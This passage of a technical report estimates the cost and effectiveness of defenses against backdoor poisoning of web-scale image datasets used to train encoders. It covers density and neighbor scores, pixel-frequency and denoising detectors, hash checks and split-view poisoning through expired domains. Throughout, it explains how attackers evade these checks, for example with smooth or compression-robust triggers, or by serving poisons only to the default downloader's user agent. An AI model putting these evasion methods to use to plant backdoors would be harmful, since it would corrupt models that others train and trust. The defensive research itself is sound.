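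Web images cause a further problem for small batches. If a billion images include 300,000 of Rottweilers, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.6 of them on average. A clean Rottweiler image then has no close neighbors either, so it may look about as isolated as a poisoned one. The same is true of nearly every subject, because a subject has to make up 0.8% of the collection to supply 16 neighbors in an average batch.

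Comparing each image with a larger random sample would help. The sample should contain well over 16 clean Rottweiler images, so that they have one another as neighbors, but far fewer than 16 poisons. The table shows what to expect if 1,000 of a billion images are poisons, and how long the comparisons would take in the reference case.

| Images in the sample | Clean Rottweilers | Poisons | A100 time |
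|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 21 seconds |
| 1 million | 300 | 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 16 million | 4,800 | 16 | 46 hours |
| 1 billion | 300,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 hours |

A sample of a million images looks like a good choice, and at about $6 it costs little more than the batch. It still works only if the search model embeds poisoned images some distance from clean images of Rottweilers.

The method also requires clean target images to far outnumber the poisons. If an attacker picks a rare breed of dog with 1,000 pictures on the web and poisons most of them, no sample size will give many clean pictures of the breed and few poisons. Nor can the score distinguish 1,000 poisons from 1,000 clean pictures of a rare beetle by number, because each group has about one member in the sample and looks isolated.

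### Searching the whole collection for dense groups

To find dense groups instead, the defender has to let the poisons meet, which means searching the whole collection. Comparing every pair of embeddings takes

$$10^9\times10^9\times2\times768\approx1.5\times10^{21}\ \text{operations},$$

or about 2,800 A100-hours and $5,700. That is less than PatchSearch's original paste test, but it grows with the square of the collection. Ten billion images would take 280,000 hours.

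An approximate index avoids most of this work. An inverted-file index, for example, sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares each image only with members of the nearest clusters. *InSituANN* (2026) describes one for a billion vectors with 500,000 clusters, built on a server with an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The program speeds up the build by first linking the cluster centers in a graph, which it uses to find each vector's nearest center without checking all 500,000.

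With that many clusters, each would hold about 2,000 images. Searching the 50 nearest clusters would take 100,000 comparisons per image, which adds up to about 17 minutes of arithmetic for the whole collection. Even comparing every image with every cluster center would add only 1.4 hours. The 1.5 terabytes of embeddings don't fit on one GPU, so moving them would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

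Other programs link the images in a graph and search by moving from neighbor to neighbor. *Scalable Graph Indexing using GPUs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) reports building such an index for a billion vectors in under 3 hours on a single GPU, compared with 14 hours for DiskANN, an established program that runs on ordinary processors. In *ScaleGANN* (2026), indexing 100 million vectors took 57 to 97 minutes, depending on the settings. Build time grows linearly with the number of vectors, so a billion would take about 10 to 16 hours.

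Vectors in such tests often have only around 100 numbers, compared with 768 in a ViT-B embedding. If the time grows in proportion to vector length, the 3 hours become about a day. Either way, the search for neighbors is no longer an obstacle at a billion images.

Poisons can form a group as dense as the clean Rottweilers, even though clean Rottweilers outnumber them 300 to 1. In $d$ dimensions, shrinking the distances between points by a factor of $k$ raises their density by a factor of $k^d$. If the local dimension is 10, poisons only have to lie $300^{1/10}\approx1.8$ times closer together than clean Rottweilers. If it is 5, they have to lie about three times closer.

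A bigger problem is that the web contains many even denser groups. Copies of the same logo, product photo or placeholder have nearly identical embeddings, and no group of different dogs with a colored square could be as dense. Li and colleagues' rule, applied to a billion web images, would mostly delete duplicates. A defender could remove those first, but then the densest groups might well be passport photos or pages of printed text.

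### Does the encoder have to learn the trigger first?

Huang and colleagues' program expects a CLIP model trained on the same images that it checks. An existing encoder would save that training run.

However, the evidence mostly suggests that such an encoder wouldn't separate poisons from clean images. Jindal and colleagues studied backdoors that leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged, and found that the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlapped. Even an encoder trained on the poisons doesn't always separate them. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) trained encoders without labels on poisons designed for labeled data. The poisons ended up near clean images of the same subject, whereas training with labels had gathered them in their own cluster. A neighborhood score probably needs an encoder that has learned the trigger as a separate feature.

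With captions, independent encoders can do well. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, use fixed encoders that never train on the suspect data. One of their scores finds the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and averages the similarity between its caption $y_i$ and theirs:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in NN_k(i)}\cos\big(e(y_i),e(y_j)\big),$$

where $e$ is the text encoder. A truck with the caption "cat" gets a low score, because its neighbors are trucks with captions about trucks. The encoder doesn't have to notice the trigger at all. Other scores look for phrases that recur across many captions, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better.

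In 19 test settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. It also removed data when there were no poisons. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses existing encoders to compare images with captions. On CC3M, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, its method had to flag an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs to catch every poison. At these rates, either method would delete more than 50 million clean images from a dataset of a billion.

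Both papers also doubt that density alone is reliable, because poisoned and clean pairs can have similar density scores. TraceGuard's design is based on the argument that an attacker can hide an unusual density without weakening the attack.

None of these caption scores works for an encoder that trains on images alone. A second image encoder could perhaps replace the captions. The defender would look up each image's neighbors across the whole collection twice, once with the search model and once with a trusted encoder such as DINOv2. Copies of a logo would be neighbors in both models. Poisoned Rottweilers would be neighbors in the search model, but in DINOv2 they would be scattered among 300,000 other Rottweilers.

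This would take one more embedding pass, about 65 A100-hours with a ViT-B, and two approximate searches. Nobody appears to have tried using it to find poisons. It would still work only if the search model had learned the backdoor.

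## Which checks need only one look at each image?

A simpler kind of check scores each image on its own, using a detector prepared beforehand. A developer could run it while assembling the dataset and remove poisoned images before any encoder trains on them. Most of the searches described so far need a model trained on the suspect images. Even the neighborhood scores of Huang and colleagues, which take little compute, compare each image with about 2,000 others.

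### The Poisoned Data Detector

Gupta and Passerone designed their Poisoned Data Detector for this stage. ImageBind, an existing encoder with 1.2 billion parameters, turns each image into an embedding, and a simple classifier then labels the embedding normal or poisoned. They tried four kinds of classifier, and the best was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups of examples with the widest possible margin.

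Each classifier trained on 10% to 50% of a set of 500 normal and 500 poisoned images and was tested on the rest. The SVM made no errors, even after training on only 100 images. A nearest-neighbor classifier got 3.3% of the test images wrong after training on 100 images and none after training on 400. The larger tests used 26,000 images from the same ten ImageNet categories and 150,000 images of faces, half of them poisoned. The SVM again did best, including on the faces, which look nothing like the training images.

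But these "poisons" are adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier that has already been trained, and they contain no backdoor triggers. Gupta and Passerone made them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error. The altered images reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%. The changes differ from image to image, so an encoder trained on them has no repeated pattern to associate with a category. The tests therefore don't show whether the detector would detect a trigger such as a colored square on a Rottweiler.

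PGD could also alter each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels on the usual scale. Changes this large may explain why so few training examples were enough. Two small tests used other attacks, with 100 altered images each. The detectors did well against a one-step relative of PGD and less well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They had more trouble with this unfamiliar attack than with the faces, which were an unfamiliar subject altered by a familiar attack.

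Gupta and Passerone call the design highly scalable, partly because a defender can add a classifier for each new attack, but they don't report its speed. Each added classifier needs examples of its attack and produces its own false alarms. If ten classifiers each flagged a different 0.1% of the clean images, together they would flag 10 million in a billion. Even the SVM that scored perfectly after training on 100 images was tested on only about 450 clean images. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.67%, or 6.7 million false alarms in a billion clean images.

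A defender could retrain the detector on clean images with known triggers pasted on them. The detector might then recognize those triggers and similar ones, but an attacker could use a different kind. ImageBind is public, so the attacker could also test many triggers and pick one that barely changes an image's embedding.

### Why pasted patterns leave traces

A detector can also look at the pixels directly. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe sudden changes between neighboring pixels. For an $N\times N$ image with brightness $g(x,y)$, the strength of one wave pattern is

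$$D(k_x,k_y)=w(k_x)w(k_y)\sum_{x,y}g(x,y)\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k_x\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)k_y\Big],$$

where $k_x$ and $k_y$ are its frequencies and $w$ is a scaling factor.

In most photographs, neighboring pixels are similar, so the high-frequency values are small. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a highest-frequency value of about −2, without the scaling factor. Changing the third pixel to 100 raises that value to about 62. The border of a pasted patch has the same effect. Blending a faint second picture over the whole image also raises the high frequencies, because the two pictures vary independently.

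Zeng and colleagues made training examples for their detector by altering clean images rather than using real attacks. They pasted random rectangles on the images, added noise or shadows, and blended them with other images. They then trained a linear classifier to tell transformed versions of the clean and altered images apart. On 224×224 photographs of faces, it found 97% to 100% of the images with each of six triggers. They tested the detector against attacks on labeled data, but it doesn't use labels, so it could run on an unlabeled collection.

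False alarms are the main problem. The reported accuracy implies that the detector flagged about 1.4% of the clean faces in most of these tests, equivalent to 14 million per billion images. On unfamiliar data, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 still found at least 96% of the triggered images among traffic signs, but by the same calculation it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones reduced the false-alarm rate to about 17% for most triggers, though the detector then found only 46% of the signs with blended triggers. Web images are more varied than traffic signs and include screenshots, collages and pictures with printed captions, which have many sharp edges unrelated to any attack.

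The detector should detect pasted patches, blended pictures and fine noise. Detection is less certain for the colored square used by Saha and colleagues, because its inside is blurry and most of the trace would come from its border, which an attacker could soften. Zeng and colleagues optimized a trigger that has no unusual high frequencies. With 10% of the labeled CIFAR-10 images poisoned, it succeeded 97% of the time. A similar trigger for traffic signs reduced the detection rate to 55%, and retraining the detector on smooth triggers raised it to 86%.

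### What compression removes

Web images have usually gone through JPEG compression, which applies the same transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds the results. It rounds high frequencies most coarsely, so a faint, fine pattern may disappear while the border of a bold patch remains. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 pixels to 224 also averages out finer patterns, because it merges four or five pixels into one along each side. Compression and resizing can weaken an attack, but they can also erase the traces that a frequency detector relies on.

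In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both clean and poisoned images before training to measure the effect on attacks against labeled data. With JPEG 2000 on CIFAR-10, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies succeeded only 12% of the time, while one that slightly warps the whole picture still succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could therefore stop some invisible triggers by recompressing every image, without detecting which ones are poisoned.

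An attacker who expects compression can make it part of the trigger. Li and colleagues had the encoding program keep more detail in some regions than in others, in a checkerboard pattern. The image looks normal, but the uneven sharpness triggers the attack, which succeeded 99.6% of the time with JPEG 2000. In a test with traffic signs, after the images were compressed again as ordinary JPEGs at the default quality, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time with a coarse checkerboard and 89% with a finer one.

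They then trained a linear frequency detector on images with this trigger. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on triggered images and on clean images, was 87% for the coarse checkerboard and 71% for the finer one. When they trained it on the finer pattern and tested it on the coarse one, balanced accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a different attack. Strong JPEG compression suppressed the attack's fine trigger, but a lower-frequency version still worked under milder compression.

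### Comparing an image with denoised copies

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, look for poisons by checking how much denoising an image changes a model's output. They make two copies of each image. One replaces every pixel with the median of the pixels around it, and the other uses a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look alike. A classifier then converts the original and the copies into lists of class probabilities $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The image's score is

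$$s=\lVert v-v_1\rVert_1+\lVert v-v_2\rVert_1,$$

the total difference between the original's probabilities and those of each copy. The defender deletes a fixed share of the images with the highest scores.

The method was developed for labeled data and needs more than one look at each image, because the classifier must first train on the suspect images and their labels and then run three times per image.

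Still, one test is unusually relevant to large collections because its poisons were rare. Zhao and Lao planted 400 poisons among 1.08 million ImageNet images, or about 0.04%. Deleting the top 1% of images removed 57% of the poisons and cut the attack success rate from 48% to 9%. Deleting 4% removed 84%, and the attack no longer worked. Even at 1%, only about 230 of the 10,800 deleted images were poisons.

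Results depend heavily on the trigger. When Zhao and Lao deleted 30% of the images in CIFAR-10, they caught 97% of the poisons with a small pasted pattern using the median copy alone, compared with 1.5% using the averaged copy alone. Against a smooth wave pattern spread across traffic signs, deleting 10% of the images removed 9% of the poisons, no better than deleting at random, and deleting 30% removed 40%. An attacker who knows the method would therefore choose a smooth trigger, or a large one, because a median filter with a small window would hardly change the inside of a 50×50 square.

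Zhao and Lao needed about 57 hours to process the ImageNet images. At that rate, a billion images would take about 53,000 hours on the same machine. Most of that time probably goes to denoising, which their program did one step at a time, so a better program could be much faster.

A defender without labels could compare an image's embeddings before and after denoising, rather than its class probabilities, although nobody appears to have tested this on poisoned web images. Using an existing encoder would avoid training on the suspect data. But if that encoder has never learned the trigger, denoising may change the embedding in much the same way with or without the trigger.

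Newer detectors for labeled data don't remove this obstacle. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs each image's features from those of clean images in the same class and looks for a shared pattern in what is left over. On three small datasets, it found more than 99.5% of the poisons on average, with false positive rates below 2%. It also used 30 clean, labeled images per class and a classifier trained on the suspect data. If a defender replaced the classes with 25,000 clusters, 30 images per cluster would come to 750,000 clean images, which would take more than 1,000 hours to inspect at five seconds each.

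### A filter for a known trigger

When the defender already knows a trigger, the small classifier from the last step of PatchSearch can check each image in one look, without a search model or clusters. The defender might learn the trigger from a published attack, a scan of an older encoder, or a reviewer who noticed the same square in several pictures.

Tejankar and colleagues built the classifier from a ResNet-18 with half of its usual blocks. They trained five copies, each for at most 2,000 steps of 32 images, so preparing a new filter takes little compute. During training, they randomly resized the pasted patches to between 20 and 80 pixels, which should help the filter recognize triggers that a website has shrunk or enlarged.

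In the PatchSearch tests, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.36% to 0.76% of the clean images. A filter for a known trigger could raise fewer false alarms, because the defender can train it on the exact pattern, without the bits of surrounding image that PatchSearch cuts out along with it. The defender could also train it on many more clean images, especially color charts, mosaics and other things that resemble the trigger. How much this would reduce false alarms is unknown.

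This filter finds only the trigger it was trained on and very similar ones. An attacker can easily avoid it by generating another random 4×4 image and enlarging that. The filter is more useful after someone discovers an attack, because the defender can then search older collections for the same trigger.

### What a check adds to the cost of curation

If a developer has kept the embeddings computed during curation, a linear classifier needs only

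$$10^9\times768\times2\approx1.5\times10^{12}\ \text{operations},$$

or about a hundredth of a second on the A100 in the reference case. Reading the 1.5 terabytes of embeddings takes far longer, about two and a half minutes at an assumed 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, reading all the images takes about four hours uncompressed. JPEG files are smaller, but a program has to decode them.

The table gives estimates for one billion images. It counts only arithmetic and leaves out reading, decoding and denoising.

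| Check | What it runs on | A100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | stored ViT-B embeddings | 0.01 seconds |
| Linear frequency detector | pixels | 15 minutes |
| Five small patch classifiers | pixels | 16 hours |
| Linear classifier with a new ViT-B pass | pixels | 65 hours |
| Embedding two denoised copies with a ViT-B | pixels and stored embeddings | 130 hours |
| Poisoned Data Detector with ImageBind | pixels | about 600 hours |

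The last figure assumes that ImageBind's image encoder needs about ten times the arithmetic of a ViT-B. At $2 per GPU-hour, the check would cost about $1,200. A detector that worked equally well on embeddings the developer already had would avoid almost all of this cost, but Gupta and Passerone tested only ImageBind.

A defender could also reuse other outputs of the curation pipelines. LAION's pipeline produces CLIP embeddings and safety scores. DataComp's uses hashes to find near-duplicates and can include watermark scores. DINOv2's produces embeddings, groups of copies, clusters and each image's similarity to the seed images. A classifier can use the embeddings directly. The clusters can show whether the flagged images are mostly of one subject, and the groups of copies let a reviewer judge many identical pictures at once. Watermark scores may explain some of the false alarms.

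A defender could easily test whether a pasted trigger is detectable in these embeddings. They could paste a known trigger on 10,000 clean images, embed them in a few seconds, and train a linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary images. Running the classifier on 3 million other stored embeddings would show whether its false positive rate is close to one in a million. If it flagged only a handful of images, a person could look at them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for backdoor triggers. Attackers could also run the test, because encoders like DINOv2 are public, and then use the trigger that the classifier was worst at finding.

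## Can checks on an image's origin replace checks on its content?

The checks described so far look for traces of a trigger in an image's pixels or embedding. An origin check instead examines where the file came from, when it appeared there and whether it has changed since, so it works as well for invisible triggers as for colored squares. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes authenticating data instead of detecting poisons statistically, because statistical detectors raise false alarms and miss some poisons.

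Origin checks can stop one kind of attack almost completely for a few dollars. They can't replace content checks, because an attacker can also post poisoned images before anyone collects them.

### Why a published list can change

Many public web image datasets contain the images' web addresses instead of the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, DataComp's CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images. CommonPool's makers published a table of web addresses and captions, and each user runs a program that downloads the images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage dataset makers from distributing the images directly.

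The dataset's list of image addresses stays the same, but the owner of a website can replace the image at any address on that site. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers see one image and later users get another. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because when a domain's owner stops paying for the name, anyone can register it and serve new files from the old addresses.

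In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted a domain as expired if none of four lookups found a record. They then checked which expired domains were for sale.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
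| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
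| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Controlling 0.01% of a dataset cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-2B-en, 0.01% is about 230,000 images. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

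To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they returned an error message for every image. People rarely downloaded the billion-image lists in full and mostly used smaller datasets drawn from them.

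They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M. The CLIP model they trained on it gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions in the list, so the simulation had to use addresses whose captions already suited the attack. An attacker who targets an image-only encoder can use any address on the domain to serve a picture of a Rottweiler with a colored square, unless the developer filters out pictures that don't match their captions.

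### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The dataset's maintainer computes the hash $H(x)$ of each image $x$ and adds it to the list. A user who later downloads $x'$ from the same address discards it unless $H(x')=H(x)$. This stops split-view poisoning as long as nobody has tampered with the list.

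The check needs very little computation. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, which documents the most widely used download program, a thousand average images take up about 130 megabytes. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte per second, one processor core can hash a billion images in

$$\frac{10^9\times1.3\times10^5}{10^9}=1.3\times10^5\ \text{seconds}\approx36\ \text{hours}.$$

At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, that costs less than $2. The hashes take up 32 gigabytes, while DataComp reports that the 1.28 billion images in its pool need 45 terabytes.

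Downloading takes far more work. The program took a week on ten machines to download 5.8 billion images, so a billion would take the same machines about 29 hours. They could compute the hashes during the download, but they would have to hash the original files, because the program normally resizes and re-encodes each image before saving it.

The main drawback of checking hashes is that it discards harmless images. Websites often shrink, crop or recompress their pictures, and any such change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the images that were still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If the same share of a billion-image list were still online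 with matching hashes, about 330 million images would remain.

Even without a hash check, a list of links loses images as they go offline. About 12% of the CC3M images had gone offline in those five years, and text collections can lose far more. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a list of links to German academic texts, reports that only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF files tried in August 2026 could still be downloaded. A developer who plans to keep only a tenth of a list's images might accept the further loss from hashing. But the loss would be uneven, because a website that recompressed its whole archive would disappear from the dataset.

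COYO-700M publishes a perceptual hash of each image, a value that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the image. These hashes give little protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

Storing the images themselves avoids the problem of depending on outside addresses. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) did this for 12 million public-domain pictures. A company that trains on pictures from its own platform, as Siméoni and colleagues did, also avoids the problem.

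### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

When Carlini and colleagues began, only the two smallest datasets in the table had cryptographic hashes, and most download programs for them ignored the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, the maintainers added hashes to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool has a SHA-256 hash for every image, which *DataComp* (2023) lists as a safeguard against poisoning. But three web datasets released after the warning, including OBELISC, had no hashes.

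Several of the largest lists include hashes. The img2dataset program records the hashes of the images it downloads by default, but compares them with those in the list only if the user turns on the check. There seem to be no figures on how many users do.

LAION (2024) relies on MD5, an older hash function, to protect Re-LAION-5B, its revised list of 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Practical attacks on MD5 let someone create two files with the same hash, but not a file that matches one someone else made. An attacker would therefore have to post the harmless file before the list came out and replace it with the poisoned one later. *Trainwreck* (2023), which recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead, overstates the danger when it warns that attackers may easily alter a poisoned image to match an existing MD5 hash.

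LAION also used hashes of known illegal images and links, supplied by child-protection organizations, to remove 2,236 links without opening any of the files. Developers could share hashes of known poisons in the same way, but an attacker could evade detection by changing one pixel in every copy.

### Checks on domains, dates and signatures

A defender who doesn't want to discard every changed image can look for other signs of tampering, such as a domain registered after the list came out. At LAION-400M's ratio of domains to images, a billion images would come from about 14 million domains. Checking all the registration records would take 16 days at an assumed ten lookups per second.

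In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), about 10% of 1.5 million domains had no readable creation date. A new date can also be a false alarm. Carlini and colleagues found two domains whose owners had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. An attacker can pass this check by breaking into an existing website or buying a domain directly from its owner, since neither changes the creation date. Security researchers routinely use registration records, but no dataset maintainer appears to have reported using them to screen training images.

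A developer could also limit the number of images from each domain. With a limit of ten, an attacker who wants 1,000 poisons in the dataset needs 100 domains, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed $10 each. But that limit would leave at most 140 million of the billion images, and it would drop nearly everything from a large photo-sharing site, which counts as one domain. Limits per uploader make more sense for such sites, but usually only the site's owner knows who uploaded what, and an attacker can open more accounts. Such limits remain a proposal, with no published test against poisoning.

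Carlini and colleagues suggest a stricter rule of trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. The attacker then has to place each poisoned pair on many sites. Applied to unlabeled images, the rule would also remove most personal photographs, which appear in only one place.

Comparing two crawls shows which images have changed. Carlini and colleagues did this for LAION-400M, using CLIP embeddings because nobody had saved the original files. By their measure, 183 million of the 408 million images changed between the dataset's release in November 2021 and their own download in August 2022. Because 175 million of these already differed in April, some of the difference may come from how the two groups processed the images rather than from changes on the web. Either way, changed images are far too common for a change alone to be suspicious.

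They then looked for domains with both a new owner and changed images, the pattern a split-view attack would leave. They found no malicious domain in either CC3M or LAION-400M, though they inspected only a few thousand of the LAION-400M domains. The one CC3M domain that matched belonged to someone who had bought it to show advertisements.

An attacker can pass a comparison of crawls by serving the poison both times, and can also show different images to different visitors. About 77% of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged were labeled as coming from the same outdated version of Firefox, which is img2dataset's default label. A website could send poisons only to visitors with that label and harmless pictures to everyone else, including a maintainer who checks the links with an ordinary browser. Hashes don't have this weakness, because the user checks the downloaded file itself.

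Crawling twice gives moderators time to act. On English Wikipedia, about half of all reversions of bad edits happen within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. An attacker who posts a picture there just before a crawl would therefore often fail if the developer kept only pictures still online a day later.

Content credentials are signed records, attached to a media file, of who made it and how it has been edited. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes one credential for a whole dataset, which can list the individual images and their credentials. An attacker can also attach a valid credential to a poisoned image, so a credential helps only if the defender has a reason to trust its signer. Re-encoding an image usually strips its credentials. No figures appear to exist on how many web images carry credentials, but requiring them today would probably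 remove almost the entire dataset.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend hashes, repeated crawls, content credentials and agreement across websites, but give no evidence of how many developers follow this advice.

### Poisons posted before the crawl

A matching hash proves that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it, so an image that was already poisoned by then will pass. An attacker can post pictures of Rottweilers with a colored square on ordinary websites and wait for a crawl to collect them, without buying an expired domain or replacing a file. This is less predictable than split-view poisoning, because the attacker doesn't know which pages a future crawl will include. That uncertainty may not matter much if 1,000 poisons are enough, since the attacker can post many more than that.

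When the maintainer computes the hashes also matters. LAION built LAION-5B from web data up to September 2022 and computed the hashes in early 2023. If it computed them from newly downloaded images, the list contains the poisoned version's hash for any image an attacker replaced in between.

Developers who crawl the web themselves have no earlier version to compare with. The NSA and its partners make this point about web-crawled data in general, and it applies to the raw pools behind several of the largest encoders. A hash protects their images only after they are downloaded.

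### Using origin data to narrow the search

Origin data may be most useful for choosing which images to put through a compute-heavy check. Suppose a developer downloads a billion listed images and keeps those that no longer match their listed hash, because discarding them would remove too much of the dataset. The developer marks an image as suspect if it has changed since the list came out and its domain was registered after that date. Suppose 1% of the images are suspect, a guess based on the shares of expired domains in the large lists, and an attacker placed all 1,000 poisoned images on bought domains.

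The table compares searching every image with searching only the suspect images. It does this separately for the paste test, at 1,000 encoder runs per image, and for the detector from the earlier example, which flags 95% of poisoned images and 0.1% of clean ones.

| | All images | Suspect images |
|---|---|---|
| Images to search | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Share of poisons | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
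| Paste test on every image | 65,000 A100-hours | 650 A100-hours |
| Cost of the paste test | $130,000 | $1,300 |
| Clean images the detector flags | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Time to review all flagged images | 1,390 hours | 15 hours |

Training the search model on only these suspects would also help it learn the backdoor. They contain all 1,000 poisons, whereas a random 1% of the collection would contain about ten. In forty training passes, the model would process poisoned images 40,000 times, about as many times as the small encoder had when its Rottweiler backdoor became strong. With a ViT-B and current training methods, those passes would take roughly 240 to 440 A100-hours.

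The poisons would also be much more common among the Rottweilers. If the collection has 300,000 clean Rottweilers and 1% of them are suspects, the search model trains on 3,000 clean ones and 1,000 poisons, so one in four carries the trigger instead of one in 300. That is much closer to the laboratory tests in which PatchSearch worked, though nobody seems to have tried it on images selected this way.

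Checking only the suspect images helps only if the poisons are among them. The search would miss poisons that an attacker posted before the crawl or added to an old website by breaking into it. A developer could spend part of the budget on a random sample of the other images, but would then face the original problem of finding very rare poisons.

Origin data can still help with those attacks if the developer uses it after a content check. Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 poisons on 25 websites with 40 images each. The detector from the example would flag about 38 of the 40 images on each site. On an ordinary site with 40 images, it would flag 0.04 on average. Sorting the million flagged images by website takes almost no computation, and the 25 sites should appear near the top of the list. As with the earlier count by subject, some harmless sites would stand out too, so a person would have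 to look at a few images from each site that did. To avoid standing out, the attacker would have to spread the poisons over hundreds of websites or hide them on large platforms among other people's pictures.
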